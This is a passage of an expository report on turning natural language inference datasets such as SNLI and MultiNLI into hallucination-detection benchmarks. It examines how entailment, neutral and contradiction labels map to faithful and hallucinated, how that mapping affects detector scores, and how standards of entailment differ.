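# Using natural language inference datasets as hallucination benchmarks: what happens when entailment, neutral and contradiction become faithful and hallucinated

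## Natural language inference datasets and hallucination benchmarks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether, if one short text is true, a second must be true, must be false, or could be either. NLI datasets are large collections of sentence pairs with human answers to that question, built mainly to train and test software that processes language. A language model hallucinates when, for example, it summarises a report and includes something the report does not contain. A hallucination benchmark is a set of examples for measuring how well software detects such errors, or how often models produce them. Some of these benchmarks take part of their examples from NLI datasets and relabel them.

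### One premise, three hypotheses

An NLI pair consists of a premise, which the reader takes as given, and a hypothesis, which the reader judges against it. A standard example has the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Three hypotheses go with it:

- "There are animals outdoors." This is an entailment: given the premise, it is true.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This is neutral. The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise leaves both open.
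- "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

The order of the two sentences matters. Dogs in a field are animals outdoors, but animals outdoors need not be dogs in a field.

The example comes from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 people worked on it through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions told workers to use only the caption "and what you know about the world". Each request fixed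 the label before the worker wrote the new caption, and nobody at this stage judged the finished pair of captions.

The captions came from Flickr30k, an earlier collection of roughly 160,000 captions for 30,000 images. People other than the photographers wrote them, so they describe scenes literally, unlike the titles people give their own holiday pictures. In *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, Bowman (2016) credits the captions with making it easy to get reliable judgments from untrained people. Annotators had no manual, only the short instructions and a page of frequently asked questions. Bowman counts this as a strength because the labels reflect what ordinary readers take sentences to mean.

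About a tenth of the pairs then went to other workers for checking, with four workers labeling each pair. With the writer's own label, that made five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, which the dataset records as correct. Pairs without such a majority have a dash instead. All 20,000 pairs in the development and test sets were checked this way, but most of the 550,152 training pairs have only the writer's label.

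Captions describe what a camera can see, so SNLI contains little about time, belief or possibility. To address this, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. MultiNLI's premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides, fundraising letters, magazine articles and fiction. The procedure was much the same as SNLI's. A worker read one line of text and wrote a sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The prompt had five versions to suit different genres, and four more workers relabelled every development and test pair. The paper defines an entailed hypothesis more strictly, as one that is necessarily true or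 appropriate whenever the premise is true, but the prompts for the non-fiction genres used the words "definitely correct".

The resulting examples read less like captions. One premise, from the online magazine *Slate*, is "I am a lacto-vegetarian". The worker's hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", and the pair's gold label is neutral.

| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
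| Premises | Photo captions | Lines from ten genres of speech and writing |
| Sentence pairs | 570,152 | 432,702 |
| Training / development / test | 550,152 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 392,702 / 20,000 / 20,000 |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 words | 22.3 words |
| Workers | About 2,500 | 387 |

Hypotheses are shorter than premises in both datasets. In SNLI they average 8.3 words, and Bowman and colleagues observed that workers tended to write only as much as a clear judgment required.

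The three labels are almost equally common in both datasets because each worker wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The balance is therefore not evidence of how often real statements follow from, or contradict, the text before them. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) note in *GLUE*, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests, that NLI has no natural distribution of inputs.

GLUE also contains two much smaller datasets, RTE and WNLI, whose only labels are entailment and non-entailment. RTE (about 2,500 training and 3,000 test pairs) comes from a series of annual competitions in recognising textual entailment. WNLI (634 training and 146 test pairs) comes from puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

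### What a hallucination benchmark contains

Each item in a hallucination benchmark consists of a source text, an answer, and a label. The source text might be a news article or a few passages retrieved by a search engine. The answer is the text being tested, often a summary or a reply to a question. The label says whether the answer is faithful or hallucinated. A detector predicts the label from the source text and the answer, and its score measures how well its predictions match the benchmark's labels. Some detectors are small classifiers trained for the task, and others are general language models prompted to look for unsupported statements.

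A recent example is *SHAM-Bench*, for which Huang and Lane (2026) pooled six existing datasets into 6,461 examples of summaries, translations, biographies and other machine-written text. Its labels are finer than usual, because human annotators marked the exact words they considered hallucinated. The share of such words ranges from 3 percent in one set of summaries to 46.6 percent in another. Huang and Lane tested seven detectors and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged words that annotators had also marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the detector flagged), which is 1 for a perfect detector. The best overall scores were 0.518 for finding the words and 0.691 for finding the sentences that contain them. GPT-5-mini, a small general model from 2025, achieved the sentence score with a suitable prompt.

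Some hallucination benchmarks test language models rather than detectors. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built *HalluLens* to measure how often models hallucinate, and it generates new questions for each evaluation so that models cannot have memorised them. NLI data is directly useful only for testing detectors, because the hypothesis in each pair is already written.

### Faithful, factually correct, intrinsic, extrinsic

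Whether an answer is hallucinated depends on what one checks it against. An answer is *faithful* if the source text fully supports it and *factually correct* if it is true in the world, and it can be either one without the other. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where they took place according to the document, "Mars" is a faithful answer even though it is false. "Paris" would be a hallucination because the document doesn't support it, although it is factually correct.

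Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) put the two standards into symbols in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They treat an answer as a collection of single claims and compare each claim *c* with a reference text *R*. They write *R* ⊨ *c* when *R* gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when *R* contradicts it. An answer then counts as hallucinated

- by the faithfulness standard, if it has at least one claim with *R* ⊭ *c*;
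- by the factual-correctness standard, if it has at least one claim with *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or at least one specific factual claim that is false.

Their reference texts are short correct answers to quiz-like questions, so contradicting one counts as a factual error. A correct answer with nothing added passes both standards, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail attached, fails both. The standards give different results for a correct answer with a *true* detail that the reference lacks. In an example from Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That may well be accurate, but the answer is unfaithful because the reference does not mention it.

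The terms *intrinsic* and *extrinsic*, credited to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), divide hallucinations by their relation to the source text. Their paper, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence machine summaries of BBC news articles. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material that is in the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not. One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and names Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A summary that mentions "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" contains an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but does not connect them in that way. A summary that calls the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith" contains an extrinsic hallucination. So does one that dates the election to 2016, because the article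 gives no year, even though 2016 is correct. Over 90 percent of the extrinsic hallucinations in the study, however, were wrong.

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later changed the wording. It calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source text, and extrinsic if the source text neither supports nor contradicts it. If the source says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source does not, the hallucination is extrinsic. The two definitions mostly agree, but "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" looks extrinsic by the later wording, because the article on the mayoral race does not say that Khan had never been mayor.

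The later wording is now usual, though not universal, and this report uses the terms in that sense from here on. Bang and colleagues instead call an output "extrinsic" only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data. Their definition can't be applied using a benchmark that stores only a source text, an answer and a label.

### The appeal of ready-made pairs

Human judgments of faithfulness are slow and expensive to collect. Maynez and colleagues used 500 of the more than 11,000 available test articles because of the cost. Human annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, labeled about 350 claims an hour. The whole dataset would have taken them some 100 hours, so *MUCH* used a language model for most of the labeling. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) puts the cost of marking hallucinated words by hand in one question-answering dataset at very roughly $3,000, compared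 with $535 for having GPT-4o label the paper's own new dataset.

Long source texts are harder to annotate, which is part of the reason so few benchmarks use them, according to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026). Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators for the paper's own benchmark were right only about 77 percent of the time, which the paper attributes to the length of the examples. When two annotators agreed, accuracy rose to 89 percent.

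NLI data looks attractive by comparison, because the labelling has already been done and paid for. SNLI and MultiNLI together hold just over a million pairs, about 155 times as many items as SHAM-Bench, and people wrote every hypothesis and supplied every label. At 350 pairs an hour, one person would need nearly 2,900 hours to label that many. The premises are also quick to read, at about a sentence each. The Stanford NLP Group's page for *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* offers the data for download under a Creative Commons licence, and most of MultiNLI is available on similarly permissive terms.

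The labels in natural language inference datasets appear to record what a faithfulness benchmark needs. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) write that researchers mostly treat hallucination detection as "an entailment classification task", with the source text as the premise and the model's claim as the hypothesis. By their rules for a claim that contains several facts, the claim is entailed if the source entails every fact; it is contradicted if the source contradicts at least one; otherwise it is neutral. These labels seem to match the definitions from Ji and colleagues, with entailment corresponding to faithful, contradiction to intrinsic hallucination, and neutral to extrinsic hallucination. Eliav and colleagues note that, for a yes-or-no verdict, one can merge neutral and contradicted into a single class, "not supported".

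Some early evidence also suggested that the two tasks have something in common. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier on MultiNLI and applied it to their news summaries. Its entailment scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, while standard measures of textual similarity stayed below 0.20. They then trained the classifier further on their own annotated summaries, after converting the hallucination labels into NLI labels, with "entailment" for faithful summaries and "neutral" for all others. Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) did the reverse for the benchmark *HalluMix*, converting existing NLI pairs into examples of faithful and hallucinated text.

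## The mapping from three labels to two

The rule that turns NLI labels into hallucination labels is a function with two possible values:

- *f*(entailment) = faithful
- *f*(neutral) = hallucinated
- *f*(contradiction) = hallucinated
- *f*(non-entailment) = hallucinated

The last line is for the two-label datasets, RTE and WNLI. The function takes only the old label as input, so a program can relabel all of SNLI in seconds without anyone rereading the pairs. It also loses the distinction between hypotheses that conflict with their premise and those that merely go beyond it, because both are labeled "hallucinated".

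When Bowman and colleagues introduced SNLI in 2015, they tested three existing entailment systems on it as a two-class task, converting every neutral and contradiction pair to "nonentailment". The best system got 75.0 percent of the test pairs right, against 66 percent for always choosing the more common label. They wanted to show how hard the data was, and the merged label suited that aim because it means only that entailment does not hold, whereas "hallucinated" also classes the hypothesis as an error.

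### How HalluMix turns pairs into test items

The fullest published use of the mapping is HalluMix, a benchmark that Emery and colleagues at Quotient AI released in May 2025. They thought existing benchmarks relied too heavily on text written by language models and on question answering, often with one-word answers copied from a single passage. They wanted full-sentence answers, several passages to check them against, and labels that came mostly from people. They also wanted items that make sense without a question, as NLI pairs do. Quotient AI makes one of the seven detectors the paper compares.

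Quotient AI's *Introducing HalluMix* (2025) lists six NLI sources: all-nli, SNLI, snli-hard, and the GLUE versions of MultiNLI, RTE and WNLI. These sources overlap. The all-nli dataset pools SNLI and MultiNLI, and snli-hard is a selection of difficult SNLI test pairs, so SNLI appears in three of the six sources and MultiNLI in two.

After relabelling the pairs, Emery and colleagues split each source text at sentence boundaries into chunks of about equal size and shuffled them. This imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from passages fetched by a search system, often out of their original order. A long report no longer reads as a continuous narrative after shuffling, but a one-sentence premise is unchanged because there is nothing to split or reorder. They also added ten unrelated passages to each faithful item as noise.

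They then removed duplicates and drew a random sample of about 6,500 items, half faithful and half hallucinated. NLI, question answering and summarization have roughly equal shares, as do the sources within each type. If the shares were exactly equal, each NLI source would supply about 360 items. That is less than 0.1% of the number of pairs in SNLI, but more than half the number of training pairs in WNLI. RTE and WNLI would together supply a third of the NLI items, though they contain well under 1% of the available pairs.

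Each finished item has four fields: the list of chunks, the answer, a label (0 for faithful, 1 for hallucinated) and the name of the original dataset. The original NLI label is not kept, so anyone who wants to know whether a detector misses neutral items more often than contradictions has to find each pair again in its original dataset. The sampling doesn't fix the ratio of neutral items to contradictions, though a random draw from SNLI and MultiNLI should produce roughly equal numbers of each.

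The SNLI example about two dogs shows the effect of the conversion. Its premise and three hypotheses become three items:

| Source text | Answer | NLI label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two dogs are running through a field", plus ten unrelated passages | "There are animals outdoors." | Entailment | 0, faithful |
| "Two dogs are running through a field" | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | Neutral | 1, hallucinated |
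| "Two dogs are running through a field" | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | Contradiction | 1, hallucinated |

Accepting the sentence about puppies, which might be true, lowers a detector's score exactly as much as accepting the one about pets on the couch, which contradicts the premise. Converting all three hypotheses for each premise also yields two hallucinated items for every faithful one, so a balanced sample has to leave out about half of the hallucinated items.

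The other two thirds of HalluMix get their labels differently. For summarization, Emery and colleagues treated human-written summaries as faithful by default and made hallucinated examples by pairing summaries with unrelated documents. For question answering, they treated the original answers as faithful. The hallucinated answers include ones paired with the wrong passage and plausible wrong answers written by a language model. In one dataset, DROP, they replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same passage, such as a different date. They also used a language model to expand one-word answers into sentences, so that "Red" became "The car is red."

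Those default labels are not always reliable. One of the summarization sources is XSum, a collection of BBC news. According to Badathala, Saxena and Bhattacharyya (2023), in *NLI to the Rescue*, Maynez and colleagues used XSum and found only 23 percent of the human-written summaries free of hallucination. The SNLI and MultiNLI items have an advantage here, since workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label and nobody had to assume from its source that a sentence was supported. The NLI answers are also much shorter, averaging 11 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 32 for question answering and 174 for summarization.

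### Other ways to treat the three labels

Badathala and colleagues proposed a mapping that keeps the three labels separate. Contradiction becomes intrinsic hallucination, neutral becomes extrinsic hallucination, and entailment becomes non-hallucinated. They justify the mapping by saying that the definitions match, which is true of the usual definition of "extrinsic" but not of the one Bang and colleagues prefer.

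They applied their mapping to a detector's output, not to an NLI dataset. An NLI classifier took a news article as the premise and a machine-written summary as the hypothesis, and its label determined the type of hallucination. To test this, they needed summaries of known type, so they started with the 500 articles that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Few of the summaries were faithful, so three annotators corrected the human-written ones and a paraphrasing model turned the corrected versions into 7,282 faithful examples. Intrinsic hallucinations were also scarce, so the researchers made 4,990 more by swapping names within an article, such as replacing Great Britain with Turkey in a summary of a basketball game against Greece. The resulting dataset, XSumFaith++, has 22,669 items divided almost equally among the three types.

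Their best classifier was RoBERTa-large, an older language model with further training on SNLI, MultiNLI and similar data. It reached an F1 of 0.75 on the three-way task without training on hallucination data, and 0.81 after training on part of XSumFaith++. To compare it with earlier detectors, which give only two verdicts, they merged the intrinsic and extrinsic labels. On the original annotated summaries, the classifier without hallucination training had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 77.0 percent, compared with 65.0 percent for the best earlier detector. On XSumFaith++ the lead was smaller, 80.1 to 74.6 percent.

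Badathala and colleagues then read samples of the mistakes and found three patterns:

- The classifier accepted hallucinated summaries that shared most of their content with the article. One summary of a competition had two competitors right and the third wrong.
- It confused intrinsic with extrinsic hallucinations when a summary contained both.
- It rejected faithful summaries that were hard to infer. One article called a building a "house" and only much later a "castle", the word in the summary.

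Merging intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into one label removes the confusion between them, which is an argument for the two-way mapping. Part of that confusion may come from the labels, since Maynez and colleagues' definition of "intrinsic" does not require a contradiction. The scores are evidence that classifiers trained on NLI data can judge summaries, but they don't show that NLI pairs are a good test for other detectors, because every test item was a summary of a news article.

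A practical compromise is to treat neutral as a less serious fault than contradiction. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, does this when it uses an NLI classifier to grade passages that another detector has flagged. Contradiction gets a severity of 4 and counts as an error, neutral gets a 2 and is described as "unverifiable", and entailment gets a 0, which cancels the warning.

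Another option is to leave neutral out. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) tests whether a detector trained on general text works on biomedical claims. It uses 693 pairs of claims and evidence from SciFact, a dataset for checking scientific claims against research abstracts. SUPPORT becomes faithful, CONTRADICT becomes hallucinated, and there is no third label. This avoids the question of what to do with claims that might be true, but it also leaves extrinsic hallucinations out of the test, so a detector could accept every unsupported addition without lowering its score.

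Some detectors go further and look for contradiction alone. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), the language model answers the same prompt several times, and an NLI classifier compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the others. If *z*ₑ and *z*꜀ are the classifier's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, the sentence's score against one other answer is

exp(*z*꜀) / (exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*꜀)),

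and the final score is the average over all the other answers. The raw score for neutral is simply absent. Suppose the classifier considers a pair 96 percent likely to be neutral, 3 percent contradiction and 1 percent entailment. The formula gives 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, a strong sign of hallucination, although the classifier is nearly certain that the two texts are compatible. With the 3 and the 1 exchanged, the score is 0.25. A version in *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a comparison of detectors on small language models, instead counts the fraction of other answers that contradict the first. There, a neutral answer has the same effect as one that agrees.

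Ignoring neutral makes some sense when the premise is another answer from the same model, because a short answer that omits a detail is weak evidence against that detail. But when the premise is the source text, an answer that adds a detail the source omits is unfaithful. A contradiction-only detector would have no basis for flagging the summary that dated the London mayoral election to 2016 when the article gave no year.

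Two other detectors from 2026 account for neutral implicitly. *HalluScan* (2026) breaks a response into claims and subtracts their average entailment probability from one. Because the classifier's three probabilities add up to one, the result is the average combined probability of neutral and contradiction, a graded version of the two-way mapping. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead compares the strongest support for a claim anywhere in the document with the strongest contradiction. If every passage is neutral, both are weak and the score is close to zero, the border between grounded and ungrounded.

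How much the choice matters in practice is partly an empirical question. HaluMap, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping*, introduced, uses both relations and so allows a comparison. It splits the source text and the answer into segments, such as sentences, and an NLI classifier scores every pair of segments. Write ent(*m*, *n*) and con(*m*, *n*) for the entailment and contradiction scores of answer segment *n* given source segment *m*. The two overall scores are then

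- support: the average over *n* of the highest ent(*m*, *n*) for any *m*;
- contradiction: the highest con(*m*, *n*) for any *m* and *n*.

One source sentence is enough to support an answer sentence, but every answer sentence needs support, so the support scores are averaged across the answer. A single contradiction is enough to spoil an answer. Before combining the scores, Chen and colleagues also compare the source text with itself and subtract the resulting averages as background noise, reasoning that a document rarely contradicts itself. NLI classifiers still often find contradictions within a document. For example, in a news report about an air crash, a classifier scored a psychologist's remark on suicidal rage as contradicting many other sentences.

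On five collections of annotated summaries, support alone gave an average balanced accuracy of 75.8 percent, and contradiction alone, which the paper reports in an appendix, gave 74.9 percent. Combining segments by taking the highest support score across the answer, instead of the average, made a much larger difference, reducing accuracy to 57.6 percent. The near-tie between support and contradiction is surprising because the two scores treat neutral claims in opposite ways. One possible explanation is that the classifier's contradiction score also rises for claims that are merely unrelated to the source text, as with the psychologist's remark. Contradiction alone would then catch some unsupported claims that the source doesn't contradict, and the near-tie would be weak evidence about whether neutral claims belong with the hallucinated ones.

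### What always answering "hallucinated" scores

The choice of mapping also changes what counts as a good score. Take 100 SNLI pairs of each label and a useless detector that answers "hallucinated" every time. Under the two-way mapping, 200 of the 300 items are hallucinated, so its accuracy is 67 percent. Its precision is 200/300, because two thirds of the items it flags deserve it. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing. F1 is therefore

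2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.80.

More generally, if a share *p* of the items is hallucinated, this detector has accuracy *p* and an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The same SNLI pairs give it quite different scores depending on what happens to the neutral ones:

| Treatment of SNLI labels | Share hallucinated | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way mapping | 2/3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Two-way mapping, balanced half and half | 1/2 | 50% | 0.67 |
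| Neutral pairs dropped | 1/2 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Only contradiction counts as hallucinated | 1/3 | 33% | 0.50 |

Emery and colleagues were therefore sensible to balance HalluMix. The best F1 on it, 0.84, is well above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything, but it would hardly stand out on an unbalanced set where that detector could score 0.80. Even on a balanced set, F1 can give very different detectors the same score. Suppose a detector catches every contradiction, accepts every neutral hypothesis and never flags a faithful answer. If the two kinds of hallucinated item are equally common, it has perfect precision and a recall of one half, so its F1 is also 0.67. Its accuracy is 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for the detector that flags everything.

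The biomedical test by Chundru and Biswas shows why this baseline is worth computing. Their detector, trained on general text, had an accuracy of 0.349 and an F1 of 0.517 on 106 SciFact pairs, and they note that it called nearly all the claims hallucinated. If 37 of the 106 claims were hallucinated, always giving that answer would produce exactly these scores. A version trained only on SciFact had a lower F1 (0.488) but a higher accuracy (0.604). Judged by F1, training on SciFact made the detector worse, even though the original did no better than a constant answer.

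### The argument for the two-way mapping

Emery and colleagues state their rule without arguing for it at length. They do define hallucination as content that the source does not support or that contradicts it, which covers neutral and contradiction alike. Together with the purpose of the benchmark, this suggests an argument with four premises:

1. An answer is faithful if the source text fully supports it, and hallucinated otherwise.
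2. If annotators labelled a pair as entailment, the premise fully supports the hypothesis.
3. If they gave it any other label, the premise does not fully support the hypothesis.
4. The lack of support in these pairs resembles hallucination in the output of language models.

Therefore, a detector's score on the relabelled pairs indicates how well it will detect hallucinations in model output.

The first three premises are enough to make the new labels correct. Premise 1 is a definition, and a benchmark is free to adopt it. Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues (2025) in effect reject it in *FACTOID*, where they point out that a lack of entailment need not indicate hallucination, because the text used for checking may contain too little information or deal with another aspect of the topic. They are right if the standard is factual correctness, since a true statement does not become false because a retrieved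 web page omits it. By the standard of faithfulness, however, an answer is hallucinated if the source contains too little information to support it. The objection still has some force against premise 4, since a set of harmless additions may be a poor substitute for the errors that people want a detector to find.

Premise 4 is also the easiest for researchers to do without. Eliav and colleagues treat hallucination detection as an entailment task, much as premises 1 to 3 suggest, but they did not test their method on SNLI or MultiNLI. They chose three datasets, for fact verification, question answering and summarization, because language models had generated the statements in them. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, list 13 settings in which language models produce text, and credit HalluMix with covering four: open-ended questions, questions about a given text, retrieval-augmented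 generation and summarization. People rarely ask language models to write a sentence that might be true of a photograph, and NLI is not one of the 13 settings.

The following sections test premises 2 to 4.

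## Entailment and support by the source

Premise 2 of the argument for the two-way mapping is that the source text fully supports the hypothesis in every pair that annotators labelled as entailment. Whether this is true depends on how much readers may add to a text from their own knowledge. Linguists, NLI annotators and people who check machine-written answers against sources have answered that question differently.

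### Three standards

Logical entailment is the strictest standard. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes the definition used in linguistics: sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every model (roughly, every way the world could be) in which A is true. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal from semantic entailment. Formal entailment has to hold whatever the non-logical words mean. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is tall", and would still do so if "tall" meant "Danish". Semantic entailment keeps the ordinary meanings of words fixed. The caption about two dogs running through a field entails "There are animals outdoors" only semantically, because the inference depends on dogs being animals. A formal standard would reject most paraphrases, so only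 semantic entailment is useful for judging answers.

The annotators' standard is looser. SNLI's workers wrote what was "definitely" true given the caption and their knowledge of the world, and a sentence can pass that test despite a possible exception if nobody thinks of the exception or takes it seriously. For example, SNLI pairs the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport." Bowman and colleagues list five annotators' votes for this pair, all for entailment, even though the players could be boys. *Stress-Testing* uses the term "entailment by democracy" for labels that record what most people would infer, and considers them reasonable for studying inference in everyday language, but a faithfulness benchmark has a different purpose.

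The third standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), comes from work on checking generated text. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree that "According to *P*, *s*". Annotators used an everyday version of this test, asking themselves whether they could accurately put "according to the news article" in front of a summary. They had to apply it strictly, without assuming anything beyond what the text conveys, and one unsupported detail failed the whole answer. The test did not cover whether the source itself was correct.

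NLI annotators see both sentences at once, whereas AIS annotators first read the answer without the source and decide whether they can tell what it means. "He was 25 years old" is unclear on its own, but after a question about George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at this stage because readers who can see it tend to forgive an unclear answer and fill in what is missing.

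AIS is strict but allows some reasoning. If the source gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, the claim that he was 25 at the time is attributable, although no sentence gives his age. A harder case is a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with an answer that puts the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy at 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that the answer refers to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues list this among the difficult cases because such knowledge varies from person to person.

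### Background knowledge, probability and implicature

The three standards give the same result for most simple paraphrases but differ on inferences that need outside facts, inferences that are very probable but not certain, and things a speaker suggests without stating.

A newspaper article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus is a good example of the first kind. It reports that he became the youngest person to wear "a green jacket" in 1963 and had six of them by 1986. A language model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who follow golf know that the Masters winner receives the jacket, so they will find the summary fully supported. Other readers can't connect the jacket to the tournament. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to criticise the "generic hearer" of AIS, because real annotators differ in what they know, as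 Rashkin and colleagues had themselves conceded.

Ding and colleagues' solution is to give such sentences their own label. Let *D* be the source document, *E* the facts about the world outside it, and *s* a sentence of the summary. Then

- *s* is supported if *D* ⊨ *s*;
- *s* is "out-dependent" if *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* and *E* together entail *s*.

Knowledge of the language does not count as part of *E*, so a reader may use the fact that dogs are animals without going outside the document. A supported sentence is explicit if every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent in the document, and implicit otherwise. For instance, one article reports that Eugene has won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships, and that the 2007 event in Osaka "was also awarded without a bidding process". A summary that says Eugene's was not the first championships awarded without bidding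 is implicitly supported.

Two graduate students applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from summaries written by language models. They found 61 percent of the sentences explicitly supported, 13 percent implicitly supported, 9 percent out-dependent and about 15 percent unfaithful. The error rate is therefore about 24 percent if out-dependent sentences count as hallucinated and about 15 percent if they count as faithful. SNLI and MultiNLI have no separate label for out-dependent sentences. The SNLI instructions allowed workers to use outside knowledge when writing a "definitely true" hypothesis, and the dataset labels those hypotheses as entailment along with the rest.

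*Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) presents a dataset that accepts very probable inferences as well as definite ones. Each item has four captions of the same photograph as its premises and a shortened fifth caption, from that photograph or an unrelated one, as its hypothesis. Annotators could answer yes if the hypothesis "definitely (or very probably)" described the scene. For details that the captions left out, the instructions added that "it is probably safe to assume the extra information is true". This is close to the opposite of a faithfulness rule, under which annotators look for extra information in order to flag it.

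One of the captions in the dataset is "A young woman gives directions to an older woman outside a subway station", the hypothesis is "Women standing", and the gold label is entailment. The women are very probably standing, but the caption doesn't mention their posture, and one of them could be on a bench or in a wheelchair. Lai and colleagues examined 100 items and judged that 14 of the 31 entailments among them needed world knowledge. The share in SNLI is probably lower, because Lai and colleagues replaced SNLI's "definitely" with a weaker phrase, to capture what readers assume as well as what follows logically, and removed hypotheses that shared many words with the captions. HalluMix does not include their dataset, but it does include RTE, and the guidelines for the first RTE competition also accepted very probable inferences.

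An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." Most people would conclude that Sophie would rather not go, but her answer doesn't entail this, since she could add "but I'll come anyway" without contradicting herself. AIS doesn't make clear whether her answer supports that conclusion. Annotators may not assume anything beyond what the text conveys, but her answer arguably conveys a polite refusal.

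### The dispute over world knowledge

NLI researchers were arguing about these cases ten years before SNLI. In 2005, after the first RTE competition, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to calling the task "entailment". According to Poliak, they preferred "textual inference" because the examples often required implicatures and world knowledge as well as entailments. They also wrote that language software "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world", though they did expect it to handle inferences from text.

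In a 2006 reply, Christopher Manning agreed that the task had moved a long way from what linguists mean by "entailment", but he did not want to keep world knowledge out. According to the summary of his position in *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025), the goal is to model the inferences of a typical, informed and attentive reader who uses everyday knowledge. The abstract of a talk Manning gave that year in Stanford University's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes. In his example, Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A reader should conclude that Bush has met Prodi and that the US has farming subsidies.

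Neither conclusion requires much knowledge of politics. The first reverses the sentence, and the second relies on the fact that people normally talk of abolishing only things that exist, so a strict source checker could accept both. The disagreement matters more for cases like the green jacket, where drawing the conclusion takes more than the text and a knowledge of English.

For software meant to understand language in general, Manning's view seems the better one, since writers leave out what they expect readers to know. It also prevailed in practice. Manning co-authored SNLI, and the phrase "what you know about the world" in its instructions sums up his position. But faithfulness is a narrower question than understanding. Someone who checks a summary against its source wants to distinguish claims that came from the document from claims that came partly from the reader's memory, even if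 both are true.

### How many entailments are implied?

*Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how often "faithful" labels depend on more than the text. It divides entailments into explicit and implied. An explicit entailment follows from the meanings of the words and the grammar, for example by paraphrase or by working out what a pronoun refers to. An implied entailment also depends on something else, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge, an implicature or the reading of a figure of speech. In one of the paper's stories, Alex has forgotten to bring a bag to the grocery store and tells the cashier he needs to purchase one. The story explicitly entails that Alex needs to buy a bag and implies that the store doesn't give bags away.

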